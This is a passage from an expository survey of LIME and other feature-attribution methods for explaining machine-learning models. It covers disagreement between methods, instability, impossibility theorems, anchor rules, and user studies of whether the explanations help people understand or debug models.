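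The study compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from sampled copies) and Integrated Gradients, using enough copies that sampling noise had little effect. For a neural network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods disagreed less on tables than on text, though they disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with sign agreement of 0.92 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. Both scored the same image patches, so they had more in common than methods that score individual pixels.

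Two methods can disagree even when both are working correctly. The earlier example, *f*(*x*) = *x*, shows this when *x* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. For an input of 1.2, LIME's weight is −0.09, SHAP's score is +0.2 and the gradient is +1. A user who sees only the signs would think LIME contradicts the other two, even for a model this simple, but the three numbers measure different things.

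Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Later papers try to reduce the disagreement. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) combine the feature rankings of several methods into one, leaving out LIME and SHAP because of their known instability. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the black box so that different methods agree more about it. Agreement between methods is useful evidence if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But on Amoukou and Brunel's function that switches at *x*₆ = 0, LIME and SHAP both give weight to features that have no effect near the input. Combining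 rankings also mixes answers to different questions, so the reader may no longer know what comparison a high rank describes.

### When an explanation should change

Some of the instability in explanations comes from the black box itself, and an accurate explanation has to show it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection themselves, using the example of an image classifier that relies on the object in the picture and, for some pictures, on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier would want the explanation to include the noise, while someone learning about the objects would want an explanation more stable than the classifier. LIME's criterion concerns the model's response, so it supports including the noise.

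Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, give theoretical support for the objection. They prove for SHAP that if the black box's output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between nearby inputs, the explanation changes by at most

$$2\sqrt{d}\,L$$

per unit, where *d* is the number of features and distances are Euclidean. When they trained neural networks to be smoother, the explanations of nearby points became more alike. Their theorems don't cover LIME, and no such limit can hold for LIME with bins. The model *f*(*x*) = *x* has an *L* of 1, yet its LIME weight jumps at every edge.

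The objection therefore justifies a change in explanation between nearby inputs only if the black box behaves differently around them. On Amoukou and Brunel's function, the explanation should switch from *x*₁ and *x*₂ to *x*₃ and *x*₄ as *x*₆ passes zero. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the explanation should stay the same. In Friedman's income model, a person just below the peak age and a person just above it have almost the same predicted income, but the slope for age is positive for the first and negative for the second.

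The black box can't account for a difference between reruns, since the model and the input are the same. The jump in the linear example comes entirely from the bins. Explanations can legitimately differ between kernel widths or between methods when each is used to answer a different question, but then the user needs to know which question the chart is meant to answer, and a LIME chart doesn't show its kernel width.

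### Stable explanations that are wrong

An explainer that gave every input the same chart would have a Lipschitz estimate of zero, and its output would not change across reruns. LIME with bins does this on a smaller scale, giving the same surrogate to all inputs that share the same bins. If the black box's output varies among those inputs, the surrogate must be wrong about some of them.

Garreau and von Luxburg's linear model is a clearer case, because all ten of its features lost their weight when LIME used five bins. The result was the same in 100 runs, and more copies would only bring the weights closer to the same wrong answer. The usual fidelity check may also miss this kind of change. In Patel's experiment, the surrogates' median R-squared stayed within 0.002 of its original value whichever age ranges he used, even when the weight of age changed about three times as much as it did between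 reruns.

Zhang and colleagues also treat stability as a reason for trust. They trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants whom COMPAS had classified as high risk. LIME consistently selected five features: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They call these explanations trustworthy because the selection hardly varied between runs and was the same for both defendants. But LIME would produce the same pattern if these features mattered across the whole data set and some had no effect on these two predictions. On the synthetic data, where Zhang and colleagues knew the rules, LIME often selected the features that divide the data into regions and missed the ones that decided the class at the point being explained.

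## Whether a reader can infer what happens when an input changes

A reader who sees a positive weight will naturally conclude that raising the feature's value would raise the prediction. If the weight is zero, she will conclude that the value doesn't matter. One research team drew the second conclusion when it used Shapley values to study eligibility criteria for cancer trials. It took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite this case in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) and prove that neither conclusion is safe for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods.

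### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two hypotheses about one feature. For example, a user might want to know whether a model's output rises or falls as a loan applicant's credit score increases slightly. She sees the attribution scores for this applicant and can use any rule to choose a hypothesis from them, including one with a random element.

Bilodeau and colleagues judge such a rule by two numbers. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis assumed true. The two numbers add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores. For example, a coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

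The theorem makes two assumptions about the attribution method. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

Here *φⱼ* is the score of feature *j*, and *X* is drawn from the baseline. SHAP uses the training data as its baseline, and Integrated Gradients usually uses a single reference input. The second assumption is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must equal the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

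The theorem also requires a rich enough class of models. The class must include models that behave as either hypothesis says near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood in question. Under these conditions,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

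For example, suppose two models each have one feature, the baseline is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the input is 5. Between 4 and 6, one model returns *x* and the other returns 10 − *x*. Both return 2 everywhere else. Each model's output is 5 at the input and 2.6 on average, so completeness requires the feature's score to be the difference, 2.4, in both cases. But a small increase in *x* raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. If both models returned 5 outside the middle range instead of 2, both scores would be zero, although both outputs would still respond to *x*. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. They keep whatever behaviour the hypothesis requires near the input and adjust the model further away until it produces the score they want.

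The theorem shows that the scores guarantee nothing by themselves, but a user who knows more about the model may be able to interpret them. If she knows that it is linear, for instance, she can calculate a feature's coefficient by dividing its SHAP score by the feature's value minus its average (unless the difference is zero).

### A simple family of models

Since the theorem concerns the worst case, the misleading models might be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the sign of a score misleads on average, for the family

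$$f(x) = a x^n - x$$

where *n* is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and *a* comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input is *x* = 1, and the average of *Xⁿ* over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. For any complete and linear method, the sign of the score then differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

When *n* = 2 and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. If *a* = 1, the score is −0.64, but the slope is 1, so a small increase in *x* raises the output. The score and slope have opposite signs whenever *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens in 31 percent of draws. The proof assumes that the baseline's average is zero, as it is here. The result can fail when the average is positive.

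In this family, only the sign is misleading. Someone who knew the formula could work out *a* from the score and then get the direction right every time, but users of a neural network have no such formula.

### How far this applies to LIME

The theorem doesn't cover LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues class LIME as a local method, along with gradients and SmoothGrad, and list it among the methods that don't satisfy completeness and linearity. The earlier example *f*(*x*) = *x* confirms that LIME for tables isn't complete. The outputs for inputs of 1 and 4 differ, so a complete method must score the two inputs differently, but LIME with default bins gives both the same weight.

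When LIME divides a numeric input into bins, the weight it gives a bin can't show whether a small increase within that bin will raise the output. Suppose the data are evenly spread and the input's bin runs from 5 to 7.5. If the model's output rises across the bin and we reverse it so that it falls through the same values, the average output in the bin stays the same, and so does LIME's weight. The weight can still show how the average output in this bin compares with the average in other bins.

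If LIME uses no bins and keeps its copies close to the input, its weights approximate the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can reveal whether the output responds to a small enough change, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients offer no guarantee on this task. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves, which neither the gradient nor a LIME chart shows. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about gradients. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, they call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. By this standard, gradients aren't informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable.

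### Experiments with trained networks

The scores might happen to work for every model that training produces. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three collections of small images. For 20 inputs per network, they moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, holding the others fixed. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They tested how well each attribution method's scores predicted these two results at 40 different cut-offs.

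SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but not in many other cases. On images, all the methods were close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues plot the results as curves and give no summary scores, so it is hard to say how large LIME's advantage was. They suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there. A user can't tell in advance whether her own model is simple enough for these methods to work well.

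The LIME in these experiments differs considerably from the usual software. It drew 100 copies from a bell curve around the input, used no bins, and fitted a ridge regression to all the features. According to the formula in the paper, the surrogate also has no constant term. A model that always returns 0.5 would then get non-zero weights, because only the weights can produce the 0.5. This may have made LIME look worse than it is. For images, the experiments treated single pixels as features, whereas LIME normally uses patches. But gradients also failed on the images, so LIME's poor results there can't be due only to how Bilodeau and colleagues implemented it.

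### Changing several features

Adding up the weights of several features can give the wrong effect for changing them all at once. Suppose a model returns 1 if three symptoms are all present and 0 otherwise. When all three are present, removing one, two or all of them lowers the output by 1. If each symptom has a weight of 1, the chart gives the correct drop for removing any one of them but a drop of 3 for removing all three. Weights of 1/3 give the correct drop for removing all three but understate the drop for removing one.

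*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for neural networks that compute their predictions by adding up one contribution per feature. It sums the errors over all sets of removed features and finds that the smallest achievable total grows exponentially with the number of features. Part of this growth occurs because each extra feature doubles the number of sets. But this lower limit on total error applies to any fixed list of scores, including a LIME chart whose bars a reader adds up. The paper's method avoids the limit by scoring groups of features instead.

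### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact change of interest and running the model on it. In the flu example, a doctor who wants to know whether fatigue would raise the predicted probability of flu can enter the same patient with fatigue added and compare the two outputs. This takes one extra query and doesn't rely on a surrogate, which could be unfaithful.

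Checking a whole range of values takes more queries. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ of the feature's present value. She tries *n* random values in that range and reports an effect if any of them raises the output. She will never report an effect that isn't there, and her chance of finding a real one is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

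where *L* is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. If the output rises by ε at some value, it must also be raised throughout a window of width 2ε/*L* around that value, because it can't fall back any faster. The fraction is the chance that a random query lands in this window.

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries are enough to find the effect with a probability of 92 percent. If the peak is at the very end of the range, half of the window lies outside it, and reaching 90 percent takes 11 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries, four times as many as LIME uses by default. The user also has to know *L*, which she usually doesn't for a black box.

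Querying the model directly is therefore a good way to test the direction of a particular feature's effect, but it doesn't show which features to test. Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that can substitute for each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed this with "1 OR 1", where changing either input alone leaves the output at 1. A LIME chart can suggest which features to try, and a few queries can then check whether its signs are right for the changes the reader has in mind.

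### Rules that show where they apply

Even a correct answer about one patient may not hold for the next. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in 2016 that a LIME chart doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. They added that the surrogate may fit better in some parts of the local region than in others, and a reader can't tell where.

Their example in a later paper is a network that judges the sentiment of film reviews. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who inferred that "not" also has a positive effect in a review containing "not good" would be wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, develop the if-then rules they had proposed in 2016, which they call anchors. For this review, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model almost always predicts "positive". The rule applies only to reviews that contain both words.

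An anchor *A* is a set of conditions that the input meets. Two numbers describe it:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\bigr) \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\bigl(z \text{ meets } A\bigr)$$

Here *z* is a randomly altered input, and *f* returns the predicted class. A rule's precision is how often inputs that meet its conditions get the same prediction as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet those conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95 percent.

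The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It runs the black box on more samples until it identifies the best candidates with high confidence. For text, it replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech, so the altered sentences stay readable. For tables, it fixes the columns named in the rule and takes the rest from a real row, which preserves the correlations among the other columns.

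In the 2016 comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues explained models with 400 boosted trees on the adult data set of census incomes and on a hospital data set, where the model predicted whether patients would be readmitted within 30 days, later or never. A simulated reader applied each LIME explanation to every input within a chosen distance, and each anchor to every input that met its conditions. Anchors were more precise at every level of coverage. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, which had more features, because distance becomes a poor guide to similarity as features are added.

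These data sets suited rules well. Just two anchors covered 65 percent of the adult data and 81 percent of the hospital data with high precision, so the models behaved simply over most of their inputs.

The 2018 paper repeats the comparison with three kinds of model on the adult data, on records of released prisoners and on loans. One simulated reader applied each LIME explanation to every test input, however distant. A second applied it only where the surrogate was confident enough, with a cut-off that Ribeiro and colleagues tuned on the test data to match the precision of anchors. For the boosted trees, the results in percent were:

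| Data set | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied everywhere | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Re-arrest | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Loans | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |

Across all nine combinations of data and model, LIME's precision ranged from 66 to 81 percent when the reader applied its explanations to every input. With the tuned cut-off, LIME covered more inputs than anchors in five cases and fewer in four. A surrogate can thus cover as many inputs as a rule, but a real reader couldn't find the right cut-off. The cut-offs ranged from 67 to 91 percent and often differed greatly between models trained on the same data.

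### What rules give up

An anchor identifies changes that leave the prediction the same, but it doesn't show what happens when one of its own conditions fails. If the rule for a patient is "sneezing and headache, therefore flu", the doctor doesn't know what the model would predict without the headache. LIME at least estimates this. An anchor also has no weights, so it can't show which of its conditions matters more. It describes only the predicted class, so the model's probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 while the rule's conditions still hold, without affecting the rule's precision.

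Anchor rules become long when an input is close to the decision boundary. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the model gives a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change would reverse the prediction. His anchor lists nine of his twelve features, including his race, occupation and country. It applies to hardly anyone else and shows little except that the case is borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be preferable here.

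At the other extreme, if a model predicts "no flu" for 96 percent of the altered patients, a rule with no conditions meets the precision requirement, so the explanation has no content. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input, though a high precision requirement makes this unlikely. The Alan Turing Institute adds that anchors require numerical features to be divided into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that checking a rule takes extensive sampling. Günther and colleagues prove that anchors, like SHAP scores, aren't informative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree.

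Anchors therefore show much more clearly than LIME where an explanation applies, but they don't show the direction of a feature's effect. A reader who needs both could use an anchor to see where the prediction is stable, then query the model on inputs that don't meet the anchor's conditions.

### From the model to the world

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what she could do to be accepted. Raising only the education level on her form shows how the model responds to that edit. But if she goes back to university for three years, her age, savings and work history will change as well. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainable AI is causal inference in disguise, criticises explanations that treat features as if people could change them one at a time. It also argues that LIME's altered copies of an input ignore the causal links between features, so the weights need not reflect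 any real mechanism.

Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome it predicts. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. Most used SHAP, and 13 percent used LIME. In 42.5 percent of the papers, researchers did this to study questions such as which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The share was 16.1 percent in leading journals.

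Wang and colleagues tested how often such inferences would be right by simulating 81 data sets in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained the best model they could find for each data set and compared its LIME and SHAP explanations with the true effects. On average, both methods recovered the direction of the effects well. SHAP did better than LIME, though it sometimes ranked the features badly. In the worst cases, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. They treated a LIME weight as a slope, so LIME's default bins would cause some errors even if the model were perfect.

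An accurate model can also mislead because many models may fit the same data. Suppose fever and chills almost always occur together in a hospital's records. One model could rely on fever and another on chills, and both would predict equally well. LIME could describe each model correctly, but neither explanation would show which symptom is the better sign of flu when only one is present. Wang and colleagues found such differences among models whose accuracy was within three percentage points. In one data set, the same feature ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations differ from the truth.

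Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world but can't confirm them. They propose checking whether equally accurate models get similar explanations, and treating disagreement as a warning sign. For LIME, agreement between explanations had a correlation of 0.70 with how well they recovered the importance of features. But Wang and colleagues took the true importance from LIME's own weights for the simulated process, so this figure doesn't count errors that LIME makes about both the model and the process. Agreement had a correlation of only 0.22 with getting the direction right, so several models can get similar explanations that are wrong about whether a feature raises or lowers the real outcome.

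## What people learn from LIME explanations

LIME has helped people find suspicious features in flawed models, but the evidence that it helps them predict a model's output is weaker. The three experiments with people in the 2016 LIME paper all used flawed classifiers, while later researchers have mostly tested how well people can predict outputs.

### Finding a suspicious feature

Ribeiro and colleagues trained two versions of their classifier for newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, one on the original posts and one on posts from which they had removed many misleading words. On held-out posts, the original version was right 94.0 percent of the time and the cleaned version 88.6 percent. To test them elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The original version scored 57.3 percent on those pages and the cleaned version 69.0 percent, so anyone who went by held-out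 accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier.

They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each worker saw both versions' explanations of six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the version they thought would do better in the real world. Each setting had 100 workers. Workers were good at choosing the better classifier, especially when SP-LIME had selected the posts.

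Participants also chose the better classifier, though less often, when the explanations came from the greedy method, which removes one word at a time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any list of influential words. No group saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the data's serious problems.

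In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier for each person, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this once more, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, especially when SP-LIME had chosen the posts. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes. The workers largely agreed on which words to mark. Of the 200 words selected on average with SP-LIME, 174 were picked by at least half of the workers.

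In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten of its predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

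After students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the bad classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. At least 13 of the 15 students who hadn't mentioned it before did so afterward.

This is a large change, but the flaw was easy to find. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted it, and snow is easy to recognise and name in a highlighted patch. Twelve students had already suspected it without any explanation. The same students answered before and after, and no comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the change could have come from looking at the photographs again or from taking the repeated question as a hint. Since all the students judged a bad model, the experiment also can't show whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one.

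Some model flaws don't show up as an odd feature in an explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested one such flaw in census income data. They changed the ages of some high earners to the average age, 38, as can happen when someone fills in missing values carelessly. Mechanical Turk workers saw plots of the explanations for 1,000 people in the data and judged whether the model had a bug. After 15 practice questions with feedback, the 20 workers who saw LIME explanations were right 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Another 20 workers, who saw SHAP explanations, were right 67 percent of the time.

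Age is a reasonable feature for predicting income, so seeing it on a chart wouldn't make anyone suspicious. The sign of the bug is that the model treats people aged exactly 38 differently from those slightly older or younger. LIME's default bins would hide this, because a bar for ages 37 to 48 averages over the whole range.

### Predicting what the model will do

To find a suspicious feature, a reader only has to see it listed in a LIME explanation and know that it doesn't belong there. But to predict the model's output on a new input, she needs to know which way a feature pushes the prediction and for which other inputs it does so.

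The 2018 Anchors paper includes a user study in which people predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal say their own test is stricter in two ways. They required users to make a prediction for every input, because letting users skip inputs favours explanations that apply to very few of them. They also balanced the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so that a user who always gave the correct label would score only 50 percent.

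The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, a student studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back. The student next studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student predicted the model's output for edited inputs, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

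LIME's display was for a different input, so students couldn't copy the answer from it, and always answering that an edit leaves the prediction unchanged would score only 50 percent. The round without explanations matters because people learn a good deal from examples alone. Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output about 71 percent of the time on census incomes and 63 percent on film reviews.

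With LIME, accuracy rose by 11.25 points on the census data (*p* = .014) but by only 0.99 points on the reviews (*p* = .834). None of the other four methods, including anchors, produced a significant gain on either kind of data.

The result for tables is the best evidence that LIME helps people predict a model's output, but it isn't conclusive. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data, and if none of the methods had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still give a *p*-value this low about 13 percent of the time. Practice might also have helped, since students answered the same questions twice, but probably not much, because scores in the forward test fell slightly for three of the five methods.

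LIME could still have a sizeable benefit for text, since the interval for that result runs from about −9 to 11 points. The gains on tables and text differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the experiment doesn't establish that LIME works better for tables.

One of the reviews shows how a LIME explanation can fail. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Hase and Bansal changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME's five words for the original included all three, but each had an absolute weight below 0.04, while the surrogate's constant was 0.91. A student who read the chart correctly would have expected no change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

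In a larger experiment, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, recruited 335 people online and gave them tables with five features. Some never saw explanations. Others practised on ten examples with signed bars like LIME's, and then each of them predicted the model's output for some new inputs with the bars in view and for others without them. The percentages of correct predictions were:

| Data set (method) | Never saw bars | Practised with bars, tested without | Practised with bars, tested with |
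|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (LIME) | 68.4 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| Wine quality (LIME) | 61.3 | 66.7 | 83.8 |
| Forest cover (SHAP) | 58.0 | 56.6 | 94.7 |

The last column mostly measures how well people can read a chart. In a preliminary study of 20 students, everyone who saw signed bars roughly added them up and chose the side with the larger total, which requires no knowledge of the model. On the forest data, people were almost always right while they could see the bars, but without them they did no better than people who had never seen the bars.

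The middle column is closer to a test of what people learned about the model. Practice with LIME added 11.3 points on the income data, almost the same as the gain Hase and Bansal found for incomes with a different study design, and 5.4 points on the wine data. Rawshan and colleagues report that the improvement was significant as a general trend but that the pattern varied between data sets. The comparison group was also small, with only about 16 people per data set who never saw explanations, judging by how the study assigned participants.

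When the bars showed only evidence for the prediction, participants' accuracy on wine with the chart in view was 65.4 percent, compared with 83.8 percent when the bars also showed evidence against it. Some of the participants who saw only supporting evidence looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the feature values, while others ignored the explanation.

### Information that people don't use

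To find out whether an explanation lacks the necessary information or people just don't use it, Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call an agent, to do the participants' task. If the agent succeeds with an explanation, the information must be there. For predictions on the census data, they compared the agent with the people in Hase and Bansal's experiment:

| Information given | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
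|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Input and LIME weights | 86.3% | 96.3% | not tested |
| Input and full LIME display | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Input and anchor | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |

The gap of 12 to 18 points between the agent and people does not reliably measure how much information people missed in LIME's display. The agent was already about 12 points ahead with no explanation, and with 16 examples, LIME raised its score by 11.9 points, hardly more than the 11.25 points that people gained. The agent also had an easier task, because it received the explanation of the input it had to predict, including the surrogate's estimate of the output, which Hase and Bansal had withheld from their students. In addition, the figures for people combine the forward and counterfactual tests.

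Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their own experiment. Mechanical Turk workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and said whether the price would rise if the item were longer. Some also saw LIME or SHAP scores for the importance of each measurement. Workers were right 69.4 percent of the time with LIME scores, 48.6 percent with no scores and 41.4 percent with SHAP scores. After 16 examples, about as many as the workers' 15 practice questions, the agent was right 94.5 percent of the time with LIME and 55.6 percent without. LIME therefore raised accuracy by 39 percentage points for the agent and 21 for the workers.

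Here the agent and the workers had the same kind of information, but the workers used only part of it. Their scores suggest that some learned to read the LIME chart and others didn't. Without explanations, the standard deviation of workers' scores was 12.8 points, about what guessing on 15 questions would produce. With LIME, it was 28.2 points. Each group had only 20 people, so the LIME group's average score could be off by about 12 points.

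The study's conditions also made the explanations easier to understand. Workers saw only two features, because those in pilot studies had struggled with three or more, and feedback after every five practice questions helped them work out what the scores meant. In one pilot, the instructions said that a positive score meant the measurement's value contributed to a high price. Many workers took this to mean that a longer item would cost more, mistaking a comparison for a slope. Chen and colleagues therefore made the instructions vaguer. Someone using LIME at work would rarely get feedback that could correct such a mistake.

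Researchers have also begun to replace human participants with large language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its output on new texts. They used LIME as their feature attribution method. Explanations improved the predictions of three of the four models only slightly. The language models seemed to rely mainly on their own knowledge of the task. On film reviews, they gave the true label nearly every time, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test items.

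A language model used as a simulator can ignore the explanation, so a small gain is weak evidence of how much the explanation would help a person. Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a language model is less able to solve the task without the explanation.

### Misreadings and ratings

People who see LIME's display for the first time often can't interpret it. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) interviewed six people about a model that predicts rain in Australia. Three knew some machine learning, but none had worked with explanations of models. Only one could say correctly why the model had made its prediction.

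All six had trouble with the bar chart, partly because its numbers didn't seem to add up. In one display, the bar for afternoon humidity was 0.31 in favour of rain, although the model gave rain a probability of only 0.21. The numbers are consistent, but the display doesn't show why. Bars on the other side can cancel a large one, and the surrogate also has a constant that isn't on the chart.

The interviewer then explained each part of the display, and the participants' average rating of how well they could interpret it rose from 3.66 to 7.66 out of 10. Dieber and Kirrane didn't test whether the participants could use the display better. Four participants noticed that R-squared was low and began to doubt the model's prediction. A low R-squared is a reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't mean that the model is inaccurate.

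In more recent interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP scores. The participants generally understood what an explanation contained, but when they needed something it didn't contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realising that the information was missing. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct this.

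Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question, says why, and offers one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A LIME chart comes with no such warning, so readers probably make similar mistakes about which inputs the chart applies to.

People's own ratings don't reveal these problems. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating for both tables (5.36) and text (4.78), even though its measured benefit for text was close to zero. In the counterfactual test, students who rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 weren't clearly more likely to predict the output correctly. For text, the estimated difference was between −2.9 and 5.2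 percentage points, so a modest relationship is still possible, but ratings can't replace a prediction test. Knab and colleagues note that many papers on LIME and its variants nevertheless rely on surveys in which participants rate the explanations.

### Making decisions with a model's help

To make a better diagnosis, the doctor in the flu example must accept the model's prediction when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Explanations in general have a poor record of helping people do this. A meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

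In one experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from a system that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations improved people's decisions, but only because people followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. This can raise accuracy whenever the system is more accurate than its user. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time alone would be right 75 percent of the time by always following the system, without learning to recognise any of its errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model also led people to rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions, and average accuracy didn't improve.

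Neither experiment used LIME, and a fluent paragraph may persuade people more than a bar chart. But highlighted images have given a similar result. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment where 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's prediction. Adding explanations from SmoothGrad, the gradient method that C-LIME approximates, raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further improvement wasn't significant.

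The review also covers a randomised experiment that included LIME itself. Its 118 participants saw a medical image classifier explained by LIME, another attribution method, or counterfactual images, which show how the picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The counterfactual images did significantly better than both attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, so doctors might respond differently.

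## Whether a simplified and partly false explanation can give understanding

LIME's surrogate is a linear model. Few black boxes are linear, so the surrogate is almost always wrong about some inputs. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that nobody should rely on such explanations for decisions like parole or medical treatment. Several philosophers reply that scientists have long gained understanding from models that are strictly false.

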